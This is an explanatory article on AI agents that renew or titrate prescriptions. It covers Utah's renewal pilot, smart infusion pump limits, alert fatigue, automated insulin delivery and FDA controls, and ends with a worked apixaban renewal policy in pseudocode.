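# Medication Dosing by AI Agents: Written Policies, Escalation to Clinicians and Safety Requirements

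## What it means to hand a dosing decision to an AI agent

An AI agent for medication is software that can itself renew a prescription, change a dose or start a drug, whereas earlier software could only advise the person doing these things. The first such agents handle renewals. Utah has let one renew long-term prescriptions under state supervision, and ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has a programme called ADVOCATE to develop others that would also adjust the doses of heart drugs. Whoever deploys such an agent needs a dosing policy, a set of rules stating which medication actions the agent may take, under which conditions, and what happens in all other cases. They also need escalation, a way to pass a case to a clinician, who then decides instead of the agent.

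For example, a 67-year-old woman has taken 20 mg of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, every day for three years. Her tablets run out next week, and she asks for another 90 days' supply at the same dose.

### What a renewal involves

A careful prescriber would want to know:

- Whether she still needs the drug. A hospital may have stopped it or swapped it for another while the old prescription stayed active in the pharmacy's data.
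- Whether it works, which takes recent blood pressure readings.
- Whether it harms her. Her pressure may now be too low, and lisinopril can also cause a cough, raised potassium and, rarely, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat.
- How well her kidneys work, from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they fail.
- What else she takes. Ibuprofen from a supermarket shelf can blunt the drug's effect and strain the kidneys, and it will probably appear in no pharmacy record.
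- Allergies and earlier bad reactions.
- Whether she takes the tablets at all.

The last item affects the dosing decision. If her blood pressure is high because she skips half her tablets, a prescriber who does not know this may raise the dose. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medication Regimens* (1990), a federal report on older patients, pointed out this danger. Asking her is not a reliable check. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, 2021) describes a study that tested the blood and urine of people on blood pressure drugs and found at least one prescribed drug missing in 42% of the British patients and 31.5% of the Czech ones.

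The quality of an agent's answers is limited by the quality of its data. In a memorandum on the state's renewal pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared a full medical record with the dispensing history supplied by Surescripts, a US prescription data network. The dispensing history shows which drugs a patient collected and when. It does not reliably contain laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses or discharge notes, so the patient would have to report most of the list above. The Office also conceded that these missing data matter most in long-term treatment, which is the use the pilot targets.

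Human prescribers often fall short of the list too. According to the same memorandum, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care frequently works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one, although good national data on how closely clinicians check them are lacking. That makes it hard to say what standard an agent has to beat.

### Why doses are hard

Most drugs have a range of useful doses, with too little effect below it and too much harm above. What a given dose does depends on how much of the drug circulates in the body, and for many drugs taken regularly a simple relation holds:

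average level in the blood = amount absorbed per hour ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of a drug each hour. Lisinopril leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys, so if this patient's kidney function falls by half, her usual 20 mg produces about twice the previous blood level. For a drug that the liver and kidneys clear equally, the same decline would cut total clearance by a quarter and raise the blood level by a third. Two people taking the same dose can therefore have very different blood levels, and one person's level can drift over three years while the prescribed dose stays the same.

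A better test result does not guarantee a good outcome. ACCORD, a large trial in type 2 diabetes that Scialli and colleagues discuss, randomised patients to intensive or standard lowering of blood sugar. Intensive treatment lowered blood sugar further, but more patients died than with standard treatment. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46) when the trial stopped, after a mean of 3.5 years. An agent that adjusts doses to reach a target could repeat that mistake consistently if the people who set the target chose badly.

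The risk also depends on what the agent does to the prescription. A renewal continues an existing prescription unchanged, so there is already evidence from the patient, who has taken this drug at this dose for three years. Titration changes the dose in steps towards a target. It may take her to a dose she has never had, and nobody can judge a step until the drug has built up and her body has responded. Initiation starts a new drug, so she has no history with it, and the diagnosis also has to be right.

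Heart failure treatment shows how demanding titration can be. Clinicians introduce four classes of drug and raise the doses gradually over months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. Rahul Deo, a physician and co-founder of Atman Health, a company with ADVOCATE funding, warns that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm (Atman Health, 2026).

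The risk ranking of renewal, titration and initiation is only rough, because the drug can matter more than the action. Renewing a blood thinner without asking about bleeding is probably riskier than a small dose increase for many other drugs. Utah officials have proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from a pilot limited to renewals.

### From advice to independent action

ARPA-H defines agentic AI as systems that "act independently to achieve pre-determined goals with minimal human oversight". In prescribing, the goal might be to keep a patient supplied with a suitable drug, and the actions might include reading records, questioning the patient and sending an order to a pharmacy. An ordinary chatbot can discuss a drug such as lisinopril with the patient but cannot order it.

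"Minimal" is a broad term. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) describes a range from recommendations that physicians review to systems that renew prescriptions on their own. It helps to divide that range by when a human can stop an error.

At the lowest step, the agent gives advice. It might tell the clinician that the patient's last creatinine test is two years old, but the clinician decides what to prescribe and writes the prescription. One step up, the agent prepares the whole renewal and a clinician signs it. Nothing reaches the pharmacy without the signature, so a clinician who reads what they sign can still catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. At the highest step, the agent sends the renewal itself, and clinicians audit a sample or all of its decisions afterwards. By the time an audit finds an error, the patient may have been taking the wrong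 tablets for days or weeks, so the audit can only limit the harm to that patient and prevent the same error in others.

These steps apply to individual actions, not to the agent as a whole. One system could renew lisinopril without a clinician's approval, propose a dose increase for a clinician to sign, and only give advice about starting a second drug. The psychiatrists' association notes that critics would object even to the renewal, arguing that refills also require clinical judgment and context.

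### Act, refuse or escalate

An agent with authority to prescribe can respond to a request in three ways. It can act, and the patient gets her 90-day supply. It can refuse, and she gets nothing through the agent. Or it can escalate the request to a clinician, who decides.

The obvious danger of acting is that the agent renews a drug that the patient's failing kidneys no longer clear, or one that the hospital stopped last month.

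Refusing to dose is nearly safe for some drugs but can harm patients who take others. Pharmacy Times (2004) reported evidence that stopping a long-term medication causes no adverse withdrawal effects about 75% of the time, and some patients are better off without a drug that nobody should have prescribed. But the same article listed cardiovascular and nervous system drugs among those most likely to cause problems when stopped, and these account for many long-term prescriptions. The Inspector General's report adds that missed doses of blood pressure drugs can cause rebound hypertension, which is sometimes worse than if the patient had never started treatment. How often this happens varies widely by drug. Even without withdrawal effects, a patient who stops treatment loses whatever protection the drug gave her.

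Escalation takes time. If her tablets run out on Tuesday and the clinician reaches her case on Friday, the delay has the same effect as a three-day refusal. If the agent can only tell her to book an appointment, the gap may be far longer. The Utah Office mentions waits of several weeks or months for new patients. Escalations also take up clinicians' attention, leaving less for the cases that need it.

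The agent can make two kinds of error. It can act alone on a case that needed a clinician (a missed escalation) or send a clinician a case that didn't need one (over-escalation). Designers can eliminate either error by accepting enough of the other. They will probably feel more pressure to prevent missed escalations, because a harmful renewal leaves a prescription with the agent's name on it, while a stroke in someone whose treatment lapsed may never be traced to the agent's refusal to renew.

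### The case for automation

Supporters of these agents start from the present system's poor delivery of drugs that already work. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, report that US patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take roughly half of the filled ones incorrectly, in timing, dose, frequency or duration. Scialli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 45% of patients did not take their blood pressure drugs as prescribed. The exact percentages deserve some caution because major studies share no single definition of adherence, according to the review *The Impact of Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Drug Therapy*, but the problem is not small under any plausible definition.

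People stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects, doubt that the drug helps, and forgetting, and faster renewals do little about any of these. In a survey that Scialli and colleagues describe, almost 17% of Americans aged 55 or older reported non-adherence because of cost. Faster renewals help patients who want the drug but cannot easily reach a prescriber, and there are many such patients. The Utah Office quotes national estimates that 9.7% to about 25% of adults have no primary care provider, and a figure of 22.1% for Utah. These figures are a better guide to who might benefit from a renewal agent than the overall rate of non-adherence.

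The case looks stronger for titration, where the benefit is larger, although titration is also the riskier action. Atman Health states that in major patient registries only about 1% of eligible heart failure patients were on target doses of at least three of the main drug classes. It also cites a 2024 analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of 3,143 US counties. The company has a product to sell, and some patients below target presumably could not tolerate higher doses, but intolerance alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Reaching the target takes many contacts over many months, and software can provide those contacts cheaply.

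### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

The claim that non-adherence kills 125,000 Americans a year appears repeatedly in this argument. The Utah Office cited a 2014 review for the figure when it weighed the risks of the renewal pilot. In the same month, AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, called these deaths preventable. The American Heart Association's *A Tough Pill to Swallow* (2016) had also called them preventable, taking the figure from the National Council on Patient Information and Education, a patient-education group.

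Older versions of the claim are narrower. In Packaging World's *Packaging an Rx for noncompliance* (1995), a packaging industry group attributes the deaths to people not taking their heart medicine. The Inspector General's report of June 1990 likewise limits them to "noncompliance with treatment for cardiovascular disease". Later versions omit this limit, as does Stuart's *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, an undated newspaper item that quotes the same patient-education council.

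The 1990 report took the number from a March 1988 article by Peter Lamy in *The Maryland Pharmacist*, cited in an endnote, and gives no method. It also pairs the 125,000 deaths with only "several thousand hospitalizations" a year. Heart disease is very unlikely to cause far more deaths than hospital stays, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that sells adherence technology, recounts tracing a figure for deaths from non-adherence back to a volume of federal death statistics. The volume did not mention non-adherence, which is not an allowable cause of death on a death certificate. She put the figure in her 2009 pitch deck anyway. She has since stopped using it, though she suspects the true toll is higher.

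A much lower estimate, with a stated method, comes from *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* (Thompson, Wang and colleagues, 2005). The paper models deaths from coronary heart disease due to poor adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and estimates them at 37,000 a year, about 8% of all coronary deaths. The estimate excludes strokes and other causes of death. It also depends heavily on the assumption that half of patients adhere poorly, and one of the five researchers worked for the drug maker Sanofi-Aventis.

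The "healthy adherer" effect is a deeper problem for any estimate of this kind. Scialli and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis of eight placebo-controlled trials in which patients who took their placebo faithfully had 44% lower mortality than those who did not. The placebo cannot have caused this difference, so people who take their tablets reliably seem to differ in other ways, perhaps in diet, exercise or drinking. A simple comparison of deaths between adherent and non-adherent patients therefore overstates the drug's benefit, because it includes the effects of those habits.

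The 125,000 figure is therefore best treated as an old, unexplained estimate about heart disease, which could be too high or too low. West Health (2020), a policy research group, projected 112,000 deaths a year, but among Medicare patients who cannot afford their drugs, so the similar number does not confirm the older estimate. Weighing the risks of a renewal agent against its benefits requires knowing how many of its own users would otherwise have gone without their drug, and how many of those would have been harmed as a result. Even a reliable national total would not provide this.

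## Dose limits in infusion pumps, ordering software and automated insulin delivery

Software limited drug doses long before anyone built an AI agent to prescribe. Hospital infusion pumps block doses above a preset limit, ordering software warns prescribers about risky prescriptions, and automated insulin systems calculate and deliver doses without a person approving each one. Hospitals and patients have used all three for years, so there is evidence on which errors dose limits catch and how people get around them.

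### Drug libraries in infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Older pumps accepted any rate. A "smart" pump has a drug library, a table in which the hospital sets a permitted dose range for each drug in each type of ward. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose, and the pump checks the dose against the permitted range. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* (2016) distinguishes soft limits, which trigger a warning that the nurse can override by confirming the dose, from hard limits, beyond which the pump will not run the dose.

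Hospitals have to set these limits close enough to the usual dose to catch moderate errors, but not so close that they set off needless warnings. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested limits for a neonatal intensive care unit before they were used on patients. They turned errors that staff had reported into test cases (rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and mix-ups between two drugs' rates) and programmed the pumps for imaginary babies of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. Only 21 of the unit's 601 reported medication errors involved a wrong infusion rate, so even perfect limits would have addressed few of them.

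*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,738 infusions at a Bogotá hospital in 2023. Nurses overrode soft limits 9,995 times, and hard limits blocked them 5,589 times. The hard limit for midazolam, a sedative, was 15 mg an hour, and the highest blocked attempt was 200 mg an hour. For noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, the hard limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280.

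An entry of 280 is almost certainly a slip, but an entry of 0.9 could be a deliberate dose for a patient in severe shock. The paper counts both as harm prevented, so its count of blocks probably overstates the number of errors caught. Midazolam alone had 735 blocks but only 591 recorded infusions, so either nurses kept retrying or the limit was too low for some of their patients.

A drug library protects patients only when nurses use it. In Bogotá, nurses used it for 66% of infusions and ran the rest in a basic mode, in which the pump has no record of the drug and applies no dose limits. That 66% is at the low end of the 65% to 80% that other hospitals have reported for the first year. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (2019), nurses bypassed the library for 11% to 16% of infusions, which they said was because it lacked many of the fluids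 they were using.

Estimates of how many errors the pumps catch differ widely. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a study in which smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors over two years in adult intensive care, 74 of them among the most severe. The ECLIPSE protocol describes a survey of infusions running at one hospital, which found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. The surveyors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

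Both results can be true because pump logs count only doses that broke a limit, while the survey counted all errors. Most wrong doses fall within the permitted range. A pump with no copy of the prescription cannot detect that a nurse has entered 8 ml an hour instead of 5, or has connected it to the wrong patient.

Linking the pump to the electronic order should help with this. *Beyond Human Error* (2026) cites reductions in administration errors of 15.4% to 54.8% when the patient record programs the pump directly. But Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026) found only five eligible studies of such links in their review, *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*. All five compared results before and after installation without a control group, and the reviewers rated every one at serious risk of bias. The link probably reduces errors, but nobody has a reliable figure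 for how much.

### Why prescribers override warnings

Ordering software checks a prescription as the clinician writes it, for example against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function. These checks seem to change prescribing. In Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of 69 studies reported an improvement, including six of the seven in which the reviewers could isolate the effect of dose-range checks. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, and few studies of any design reported patient outcomes.

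Most individual warnings have no effect, however. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2024), a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts across 23 studies. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending largely on the type of alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders at two Saudi hospitals. Staff there overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides.

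A high override rate does not by itself show carelessness. AHRQ also reports that the share of alerts pointing to a real problem (their positive predictive value) ranged from 8% to 83%. At 8%, a doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 92% of the time but misses every real problem the software finds. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that 28 of 382 alerts (7%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

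Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, set out two possible mechanisms for alert fatigue, which are having too much information to process and becoming desensitised to repeated alerts. The 20 Australian junior doctors in Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, described both. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, while others recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it unread. Alerts were also easy to dismiss when they appeared as a doctor opened a chart for another reason. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to return to the old habit.

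The habit is dangerous because clinicians also come to override alerts that deserve attention. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often judged an override inappropriate when the alert was about a drug allergy.

One remedy is to send fewer and better alerts. AHRQ describes a 2021 comparison of two commercial products on the same patients, in which the product that used each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at finding real problems. The other remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss. Two randomised trials tested warnings against prescribing certain drugs with warfarin, a blood thinner. A soft stop had no effect, but a nearly hard stop cut the odds of the combination by 88%. Bell and colleagues report that the nearly hard stop also delayed a needed antibiotic or caused clinicians to stop warfarin by mistake, and the trial ended early. A limit that is hard to override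 therefore needs a fast way to reach someone who can grant an exception.

### How automated insulin delivery works

Automated insulin delivery is the existing technology most similar to an AI agent that titrates a drug on its own. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes. A software controller compares the readings with a target and calculates a dose, which a pump delivers. The controller then adjusts the dose as new readings show its effect. Most current systems are hybrids, in which the user still has to request insulin for meals.

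Automated insulin delivery works fairly well in older adults. The review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (2026) reports that patients spend about 6 to 10 percentage points more time in the target glucose range than with a sensor and pump that lack automation. Trials in this age group found no increase in serious adverse events, though a few patients still had severe low blood sugar.

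The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers such systems, along with automated anaesthesia and blood pressure infusions, in FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). This guidance, which is not binding, suggests several kinds of limit:

- an upper and a lower bound on what the device delivers
- a cap on the total over time, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to
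- a cap on how fast delivery can change
- a bound on how far the measured value may overshoot or undershoot its target

The cap on the total matters a great deal for insulin because insulin takes hours to act fully. If a controller calculates that a patient needs 3 units to reach the target, but 2 units from an earlier dose have yet to take effect, it should deliver about 1 unit. A controller that used only the current glucose reading would deliver all 3, and the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low two hours later.

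Commercial systems let clinicians and users adjust some limits within a fixed range. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* (2024) describes one system in which the glucose level that stops delivery can be set from 3.3 to 4.7 mmol/l. The controller's aggressiveness can be set from 59% to 147% of the typical background rate while glucose is between 3.9 and 10 mmol/l.

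*Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (2022) explains that the caps on automated insulin delivery often prevent a controller from keeping up when illness or a high-fat meal raises the need for insulin. Users then add doses by hand and sometimes overcorrect.

### When the sensor fails

A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault. The Omnipod 5, a widely used insulin system, enters one after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces, it then delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, the steady background supply of insulin, until valid readings return.

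A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The Austrian position paper *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus* (2024) gives this as the reason for returning to the stored basal rate instead of stopping delivery. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) points out that this fallback is only as safe as the stored rate. A patient whose controller has compensated for a badly set rate for months may discover the problem only when the sensor fails.

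Devices leave automatic control often enough that the fallback needs as much care as the main algorithm. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2022), participants spent over 94% of the time under automatic control but left it an average of 1.2 times a week, with about a quarter of these exits happening overnight. Common reasons included the fallback period timing out while the device waited for a calibration or a new sensor.

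Wrong data are harder to handle than missing data because they may not trigger the fallback. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* (2023) describes a trial in which one sensor read 75 to 175 mg/dL below the finger-stick value on two consecutive checks. Paracetamol can make some sensors read falsely high, and a controller that acts on such a reading may give insulin the patient does not need. Independent checks of sensor readings can guard against both errors.

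FDA also says people who have to take over from the automation need enough time to react, and need to know why the mode changed and how much drug the device has already delivered. It adds that they may have missed a deterioration in the patient while the automation was working. A controller that keeps raising the dose to hold blood pressure steady can prevent the alarm that would have alerted a nurse. An agent that titrates tablets could hide a worsening disease in the same way, so a run of dose increases should count as a warning sign.

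### FDA's conditions for glucose controllers

In December 2019, at the request of the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care, FDA created a device category for controllers that work with separately made sensors and pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote its "special controls", the requirements specific to this category, into federal regulations. The main ones are:

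- **Clinical evidence.** The manufacturer must have data from the intended patients in realistic use, and for each type of insulin, unless it can justify leaving one out.
- **Approved connections.** The controller may take readings only from glucose monitors, and command only pumps, that FDA has cleared in matching categories, unless FDA accepts an alternative.
- **Faults.** Therapy must stay safe when a connection drops, and the controller must keep operating safely when data arrive outside the specified bounds.
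- **Records.** The device must log its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
- **Labelling.** The label must name the compatible drugs and warn against use in children except where evidence supports it.

FDA applied this category again in December 2025, when FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm.

FDA has not yet replaced the broader 2023 guidance. The agency still listed it as final in 2026, with an added cover note about a new quality-management rule that took effect on 2 February. The guidance contains little about machine learning beyond requests that manufacturers describe the model, its training and its data, and discuss their plans with the agency.

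For controllers that follow written rules, FDA asks manufacturers to compare how the device applies a rule with how clinical studies tested it. If a study adjusted an infusion once an hour from a fixed table, a device that uses the same table every few minutes may behave differently. By the same reasoning, a trial in which clinicians raised heart failure doses every two weeks would not show that an agent could safely raise them every few days.

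### Applying this to an agent with many drugs

Insulin dosing differs from dosing most other drugs mainly in how often feedback arrives. An insulin controller receives a new measurement every few minutes and can correct a slightly wrong dose before it does much harm. An agent that manages lisinopril might get a few home blood pressure readings a week, and a potassium or creatinine result every few months. For a blood thinner taken to prevent strokes, there may be no routine reading that shows whether the dose is right. A renewal can also commit the patient to 90 days of tablets, whereas an insulin controller commits to a few minutes of delivery at a time. For these other drugs, more of the checking therefore has to happen before the agent acts.

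Hard limits transfer well to AI agents. Developers can also remove the basic mode, which hospitals struggle to do with nurses, by making the limit check the agent's only route to the pharmacy. This would stop tenfold errors, but not a renewal of 20 mg of lisinopril for a woman whose kidneys are failing, because 20 mg is an ordinary dose. To catch that renewal, the limit has to depend on her kidney function and on how old the test result is.

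Soft limits depend on a person reading the warning and deciding what to do, so they do not transfer directly to an agent acting alone. For such an agent, a soft limit has to become an escalation to a clinician. The evidence on overrides then applies to the clinician who receives the escalation. If only 8% of escalations concern a real problem, clinicians will probably learn to approve them unread, even without the added effect of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation.

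In titration, the equivalent of the cap on drug that has not yet acted is a minimum wait between dose steps, set separately for each drug. Interactions are harder to handle because several heart failure drugs lower blood pressure, so a safe step for one depends on recent steps in the others. FDA asks device manufacturers to study how two automated loops affect each other in the same patient, for example when one controls blood pressure and the other controls the depth of anaesthesia.

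No single fallback suits every drug. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly can cause harm, so continuing at the last dose is sensible. Continuing is a poor choice for a drug that raises potassium if the last potassium result was high and the repeat test is missing. Someone has to choose the fallback for each drug in advance, and a clinician has to be available to take over before the supply runs out.

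FDA's demand for evidence on each type of insulin would also be difficult to copy. An agent with dozens of drugs on its formulary, the list of drugs it may act on, would need performance data for each one or a good argument that results for one drug apply to another. That argument is plausible for two similar blood pressure tablets at stable doses, but much weaker for a blood pressure tablet and a blood thinner.

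## Writing a dosing rule that a machine can enforce

Writing a dosing policy consists mostly of specifying details that instructions to a doctor can leave out. A doctor can follow an instruction such as "continue if stable, and check the kidneys now and then". Before a rule engine (a conventional program that applies written rules and gives the same output for the same input) can follow it, someone has to decide what "stable" means, which kidney test counts, how old the result may be and what happens when there is no result.

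Apixaban, a blood thinner sold as Eliquis, makes a good example because one part of its label is already close to code. Many people take it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart and cause a stroke. In FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, revised in April 2025, the usual dose for these patients is 5 mg twice daily. The dose is half that, 2.5 mg twice daily, for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

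- age 80 or over
- body weight 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more

The rest of the label takes more work.

### From guidance to policy

The policy starts with the actions it permits. Each action should be narrow enough for a program to compare with an order field by field, such as "Renew apixaban 5 mg twice daily, for up to 30 days, for an adult with atrial fibrillation who already takes that dose." "Manage the patient's blood thinner" is too broad to enforce. The action should include the diagnosis because the right dose depends on it, and a pharmacy record of 5 mg tablets does not show which condition they are for. Under apixaban's label, a patient with a new clot in the leg or lung takes 10 mg twice daily for a week and then 5 mg twice daily. After at least six months of treatment, the dose for preventing another clot is 2.5 mg twice daily. After a hip replacement, a patient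 takes 2.5 mg twice daily for 35 days and then stops, so a renewal in the third month would be a mistake at any dose.

The rule then lists the facts that the decision depends on, each with a unit and a maximum age. The creatinine threshold of 1.5 mg/dL appears as 133 µmol/L in the Australian label, MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*. If results had no units, a program using the 1.5 threshold would classify a normal Australian result of 80 as kidney failure, and one using 133 would accept an American result of 4, which is dangerously high.

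The US dosing rule sets no limit on how old a creatinine result can be, so whoever writes the policy has to choose one. A shorter limit means failing kidneys are detected sooner, but more people need blood tests. Other information needs different limits. A date of birth never expires, a weight may be valid for some months, and an answer to "have you had any unusual bleeding?" is valid only for today's request.

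Preconditions are statements about these facts that must be true before the agent may act. The FDA lists active bleeding and a severe allergy to the drug as the two contraindications for apixaban. It also recommends against apixaban during pregnancy and for patients with artificial heart valves, severe liver disease or one form of antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder.

A rule for drug interactions is safer if it lists the drugs by name rather than by class. Ketoconazole, itraconazole and ritonavir raise the blood level of apixaban, so a patient on 5 mg who takes one of them should have the dose halved, while a patient already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. The antibiotic clarithromycin belongs to the same pharmacological class, but the FDA considers no dose change necessary, so a rule written for the whole class would be wrong about clarithromycin.

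An agent that titrates also needs several hard limits, because each one alone leaves a gap. For example, if an agent may raise the dose of lisinopril, a maximum of 40 mg a day would still let it go from 10 mg to 40 mg at once. (These numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.) A maximum step of 10 mg prevents that but still allows an increase every morning, so the policy also needs a minimum wait between increases. A cap on the total increase since a clinician last reviewed the patient, say 20 mg, limits how far repeated small steps can raise the dose. Renewals need a cumulative limit on days of supply, because otherwise a patient who makes three acceptable requests in one week could collect 270 days of tablets.

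The policy must also state what happens when a fact is missing. A common mistake is to treat "unknown" as "no". *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) translates British cancer guidelines into a logic language called answer set programming. One sample rule offers a pancreatic scan to people who have an abnormal pancreas and do "not" have jaundice. In this language, "not" means the program cannot show that the statement is true, so a patient whose notes never mention jaundice counts as a patient without it. That is tolerable when the output is a suggestion to a doctor. For apixaban, the same rule structure would let the agent renew for anyone whose record has no information about bleeding. A dosing policy needs three values (true, false and unknown) and should require a recorded "no".

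The last line of the policy is deny by default, which means the system blocks any action that no rule expressly permits. This is because people forget to list drugs, and leaving one off a list of permitted drugs sends a patient to a clinician unnecessarily, while the agent may prescribe a drug that was left off a list of forbidden ones.

The most prominent warning on the apixaban label is that stopping the drug early increases the risk of clots. A policy that blocks a renewal therefore also has to name who receives the case and set a deadline.

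### Utah's safeguards for particular drugs

Utah's renewal pilot uses an agent made by the company Doctronic. Its formulary has about 190 drugs and leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards still objected to several drugs on the list. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed these further safeguards:

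| Drug | Condition for renewal by the agent | Physician's later checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flecainide and, by the same reasoning, other drugs for heart rhythm | None: remove from the formulary | |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Screening questions before every refill, current laboratory values on file, first fill limited to 30 days | Visit at about day 90 to reassess kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug, then review twice a year |
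| Short, tapering courses of prednisone or methylprednisolone | None: the agent may never renew them | |
| Long-term prednisone | Physician visits must take place on schedule | Day 60, then every three months, covering blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Basic metabolic panel (salts, sugar and kidney function) on file within 30 days of the first refill | Visit at day 90 to check salts and blood pressure |

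The screening for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel covers signs of bleeding, symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, recently started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A "yes" to any question sends the request to a physician. Trial evidence supports the question about aspirin. In ARISTOTLE, the main trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation, the bleeding risk was 3.4% a year in patients who also took aspirin and 1.8% in those who did not, according to FDA.

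Some rules depend on the purpose of a prescription, such as the ban on renewing short steroid courses. A tapering course treats one flare-up and then ends, so renewing it would start a second course that no clinician had decided on.

These proposals are much closer to code than most clinical guidance, but they leave some details undefined. "Current laboratory values" doesn't specify which tests are needed or how old the results can be. "Within 30 days of the first refill" could mean before or after it. The screening questions also omit ritonavir and the antifungal drugs that require a lower dose of apixaban, so the agent would have to check the dispensing history for them.

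The proposals also seem to conflict with the existing formulary, which excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". If apixaban and chlorthalidone need laboratory results on file, they would seem to fall under that exclusion.

### A worked example: renewing apixaban

The policy below combines the US label with Utah's proposal. It covers only the agent's first renewal, so it leaves out the visit at day 90. The maximum ages are illustrative, since neither source sets them.

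```
POLICY   apixaban renewal in atrial fibrillation, version 1
SOURCES  US label (April 2025); Utah memorandum (May 2026)
PERMITS  renew apixaban 5 mg twice daily, unchanged, 30 days

FACTS    diagnosis                        max. age 1 year
         age on last day of supply, years
         weight, kg                       max. age 6 months
         creatinine, mg/dL                max. age 6 months
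         exclusions and other drugs       checked today
         screening answers                given today
         (a fact past its maximum age counts as missing)

criteria = [age >= 80, weight <= 60, creatinine >= 1.5]
met      = number of criteria known to be true
possible = met + number of criteria that are unknown

Stop at the first line that applies:
1  diagnosis missing, or not atrial fibrillation alone -> escalate
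2  any screening answer is "yes" or missing            -> escalate
3  exclusion or interacting drug present or unknown    -> escalate
4  met >= 2       -> escalate: "label dose is now 2.5 mg"
5  possible >= 2  -> escalate: "dose depends on a missing fact"
6  creatinine missing -> escalate: "laboratory result required"
7  order matches PERMITS                               -> renew
8  anything else                                       -> block
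```

Lines 4 and 5 handle missing data by counting the criteria twice. "Met" is the lowest number of criteria the patient could turn out to meet, and "possible" is the highest. Whatever the missing values are, the dose is 5 mg if both counts are below two and 2.5 mg if both are two or more. The dose is uncertain only when "met" is below two and "possible" is two or more.

Suppose three patients with atrial fibrillation each ask for more of their 5 mg tablets, and all of them pass lines 1 to 3.

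The first patient is 80 years old and weighs 58 kg. She meets two criteria, so the label dose is now 2.5 mg regardless of her creatinine. The agent may only renew prescriptions unchanged, and her current one is no longer right, so it escalates. Escalating even such a simple correction can be useful because a clinician might also ask why she has lost weight, which the policy does not cover.

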